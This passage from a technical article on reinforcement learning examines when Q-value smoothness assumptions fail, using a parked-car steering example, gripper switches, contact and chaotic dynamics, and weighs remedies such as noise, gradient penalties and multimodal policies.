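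Some guarantees assume this bowl-like shape outright. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assumes that Q has a bounded slope and, after a small adjustment, is concave in the action, in order to prove that its method finds a good policy. Concavity means that the value at any point on the straight line between two actions never falls below the straight line between their values, which rules out a bad action between two equally good ones.

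### Two ways past an obstacle

A car parked ahead creates that situation. Suppose steering runs from −1 (fully right) to 1 (fully left), and any angle between −0.2 and 0.2 leads to a crash. In the same state, the labeller correctly judges that 0.5 is better than 0.1 and that −0.5 is better than −0.1.

Now train a Gaussian policy of fixed width on both answers, using the hinge loss on log-probabilities with a margin of zero. Preferring 0.5 to 0.1 pushes the centre of the policy left until it reaches 0.3, halfway between the two angles. Preferring −0.5 to −0.1 pushes it right until it reaches −0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the losses are:

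| Centre of the policy | Loss from preferring 0.5 to 0.1 | Loss from preferring −0.5 to −0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| −0.3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The two pushes are equally strong, so they cancel everywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, and every centre in that range gives the same lowest total. Two thirds of the range leads to a crash. Both of the labeller's chosen angles have a higher loss than driving straight into the parked car.

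The logistic loss, which Predictive Preference Learning and Dual-Feedback Actor apply to log-probabilities, does even worse because its total is lowest at exactly 0. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the problem comes from fitting a single peak to two correct answers.

A critic can value both 0.5 and −0.5 highly and everything in between poorly. The policy can then move towards whichever of the two is closer. This supports another of Choi and Xu's arguments for RankQ, that a Gaussian policy usually settles on one good region even if the critic values several highly.

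RankQ can still generate wrong comparisons near the obstacle. If a successful attempt steered 0.25 and ε is −0.25, then a + ε is 0, which crashes, and a + 2ε is −0.25, which passes safely on the other side. RankQ ranks the crash above the safe pass. Successful attempts that passed on that other side would produce comparisons that counter this mistake, but a recording in which everyone passed on the left would contain no such attempts.

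### Does Beck's reply hold?

Beck argues that when a good action is next to a bad one, a policy-gradient method with a Gaussian policy would do little better than the margin loss. Beck also argues that the margin loss can remove most of the bad action's influence if the data include the good region. Both claims can be checked using the obstacle.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the parked car and 0 for crashing. A Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 passes 32 percent of the time when centred at 0, 38 percent at 0.1, 70 percent at 0.3 and 93 percent at 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.1 and learns from this reward therefore moves left, out of danger. It has the same Gaussian policy as before, so the policy's shape can't be the whole reason the pairwise losses fail. They fail because they push the policy to satisfy both comparisons at once, whereas the reward lets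 the agent choose a side.

The result for Beck's own losses depends on whether they use the direction of the correction. Suppose the two answers are corrections of 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5 and from −0.1 to −0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.2. The directed margin loss is then lowest at 0, where the car crashes, even though both good regions are in the data. The undirected loss only requires the policy to be about 0.4 away from each driver's action, and it is lowest at 0.38 and −0.38, which are both safe.

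Beck's reply is about the undirected loss, so it holds up against the example better than one might expect. That loss pushes the policy away from the two rejected actions, both of which are in the danger zone. The directed loss pulls the policy towards the two suggested actions, and the parked car is halfway between them.

### Grippers and contact

The obstacle's value also jumps at 0.2, which violates the bounded-rate assumption for every L. Robots often face similar jumps. A gripper is either open or closed, but many policies control it with a continuous number. In Choi and Xu's real-robot tests, the gripper normally switched at 0.5, so the robot could hold the cube at a command of 0.49 and drop it at 0.51.

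A single switch can make RankQ learn a difference in value that doesn't exist, but it can't make RankQ reverse a real one. Suppose a successful robot held the cube with a command of 0.4. If ε is 0.08, the perturbed commands are 0.48, which holds the cube, and 0.56, which drops it, and RankQ correctly ranks the first above the second. If ε is 0.2, both perturbed commands drop the cube, so their values are equal, but the logistic loss still pushes their estimates apart. RankQ can reverse a real difference only if a better action lies on the far side of a bad region, as with the parked car.

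Contact can cause the same kind of jump. A plug that is a millimetre too far to one side may catch on the rim of the socket instead of sliding in. The values around a contact also depend on details such as friction and bounce, which simulators often get wrong. In Choi and Xu's experiment, for example, letting go of the cube early was better in the simulator but risky on the real robot. A ranking that a policy learned from simulated successes can therefore fail on the robot even if it was correct for the simulator.

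### Chaotic dynamics

The value can also be very uneven without any switch or contact, if small differences grow over time. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) describes this growth with the Lyapunov exponent λ. If two copies of a robot start a tiny distance apart, that distance grows by a factor of roughly e^(λt) after t steps. When λ is greater than −ln γ, differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and the value may have no well-defined slope.

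At γ = 0.99, this requires growth of only about 1 percent per step. The remaining guarantee has the same form as Maran and colleagues' result, with the power −ln γ/λ. If distances double every ten steps, the power is 0.145. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller then reduces the bound on the difference in value only to 37 percent of what it was.

Wang and colleagues changed a policy's parameters in tiny steps and calculated the total cost each time. For a simple pendulum, the cost changed smoothly. For an acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the cost curve became rougher as the discount factor rose, and at 0.99 it was jagged at every scale they examined. The hopping robot's curve was almost straight at a discount factor of 0.8 but jagged at 0.99.

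These curves show the effect of changing a whole policy rather than a single action. But changing an action usually changes the next state, and the theory also covers how the value depends on the state, so Q-values can be rough in the same way. We would then learn almost nothing about 5.5 degrees by comparing 5 degrees with 6, and a labeller would probably not know which was better.

This may be less of a problem for a trained policy. Wang and colleagues examined policies with random parameters, which don't keep a robot stable. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) looks at the area around solutions that an algorithm had found for simulated walking robots. When the solution was a fixed list of forces for each moment, this area became more uneven as the movement got longer, but it was smooth and almost round when the solution was a policy that reacts to the robot's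 state. Such a policy can stop small differences from growing, like the car that steers back to the middle.

The theory also requires an infinite horizon. Wang and colleagues note that smooth dynamics always give a smooth value function over a fixed number of steps. Its slope can still be so steep that the difference between smooth and non-smooth hardly matters in practice.

### Remedies and what they cost

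Lowering the discount factor is the simplest way to limit the effect of growing differences, but it makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.8, where the hopping robot's curve was almost straight, a reward ten steps away counts for 11 percent of an immediate one. In AntMaze, Tarasov and colleagues had to raise the factor to 0.999 so that a distant goal still counted.

Noise can smooth out a jump in value. Maran and colleagues study the common practice of adding noise to an expert's actions while recording them, and prove that a suitable kind of noise gives the value, averaged over the noise, a bounded slope. Suppose passing the parked car is worth 1 and crashing 0, and the noise shifts each angle by up to 0.1 either way. The average value then rises steadily from 0 at an angle of 0.1 to 1 at 0.3, instead of jumping at 0.2. The drawback is that the policy learns from a less precise driver.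 Steering at exactly 0.2 would be safe without the noise, but causes a crash half the time with it.

In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the critic smoother by applying a gradient penalty like PreferenceFlow's to it, with a cap of 1 on how fast the estimated value changes with the action. They introduced the penalty because the critic's slope became extremely steep when a recording mixed expert and random behaviour. On one simulated walking robot, TD3+BC scored 104.5 with expert data but only 14.2 when 30 percent of the data was random. With the penalty, and with a weaker pull towards recorded actions that the critic values poorly, it scored 104.3. On the hopping robot, TD3+BC didn't need these changes, as it already scored 112.1 with the same share of random data.

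They justify the penalty with a theorem that limits the true slope of Q. But the theorem assumes that a change in one action causes a smaller change in the next, which fails for the same kinds of task as Rachelson and Lagoudakis's condition. The theorem also doesn't imply a cap of 1. With six-dimensional actions, a reward slope of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and changes that halve from one action to the next, the limit is 4.9. A critic with its slope capped at 1 would then be too flat in places.

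Like a margin, the cap has to match the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten makes the true slopes ten times steeper. For the parked car, a cap of 1 lets the values of the angles 0 and 0.5 differ by at most 0.5, when the true difference is 1. The critic can still rank the two angles correctly, but it underestimates how bad the crash is, and the temporal-difference loss spreads this error to earlier states. The penalty also takes extra computation, so Gao and colleagues apply it only every fifth training step.

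Another option is to accept the jumps and make a weaker assumption. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) shows that the slope of Q is unbounded in many typical tasks, and proposes a definition of smoothness that applies more widely and gives tighter limits on Q-values. The definition concerns how the value changes over longer distances. Suppose a robot covers 1 metre per step and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. It needs five more steps after an action that leaves it 5.0 metres away, but six after one that leaves it 5.1 metres away. At γ = 0.99, the value drops by about 1 percent each time the distance passes a full metre, so the slope is unbounded at those points. Between places at least a metre apart, though, the value changes by no more than about 0.02 per metre.

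This gives up detailed claims about actions that are close together, and small corrections and RankQ's perturbations need such claims. It also helps little when a single jump covers the whole range of values, as at the parked car. The distance still has to reflect what the robot can reach, because two places on either side of a thin wall may be a few centimetres apart but many steps from each other.

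Redefining actions can make the distance between them a better guide to how much their values differ. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020), the policy gives commands to a low-level controller, which works out the detailed movements. With this controller, good solutions covered a wider area, and the objective changed more smoothly around them. The benefit was large when searching for a single movement but much smaller when training a policy. This approach also requires training the controller first, and nearby actions can still differ sharply in value, as when a small change in steering makes a car hit a parked car instead of passing it.

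A policy with several peaks, such as the energy-based one that CLIC trains, deals with the parked car directly, because each correction can shape its own peak. But such a policy is harder to train, and it has to stick to its choice. A car that chooses a side again ten times a second may steer left, then right, then left again, and hit the parked car. Planning several actions at once, as Diffusion Policy does, makes this less likely, but the car then reacts more slowly if the parked car pulls out.
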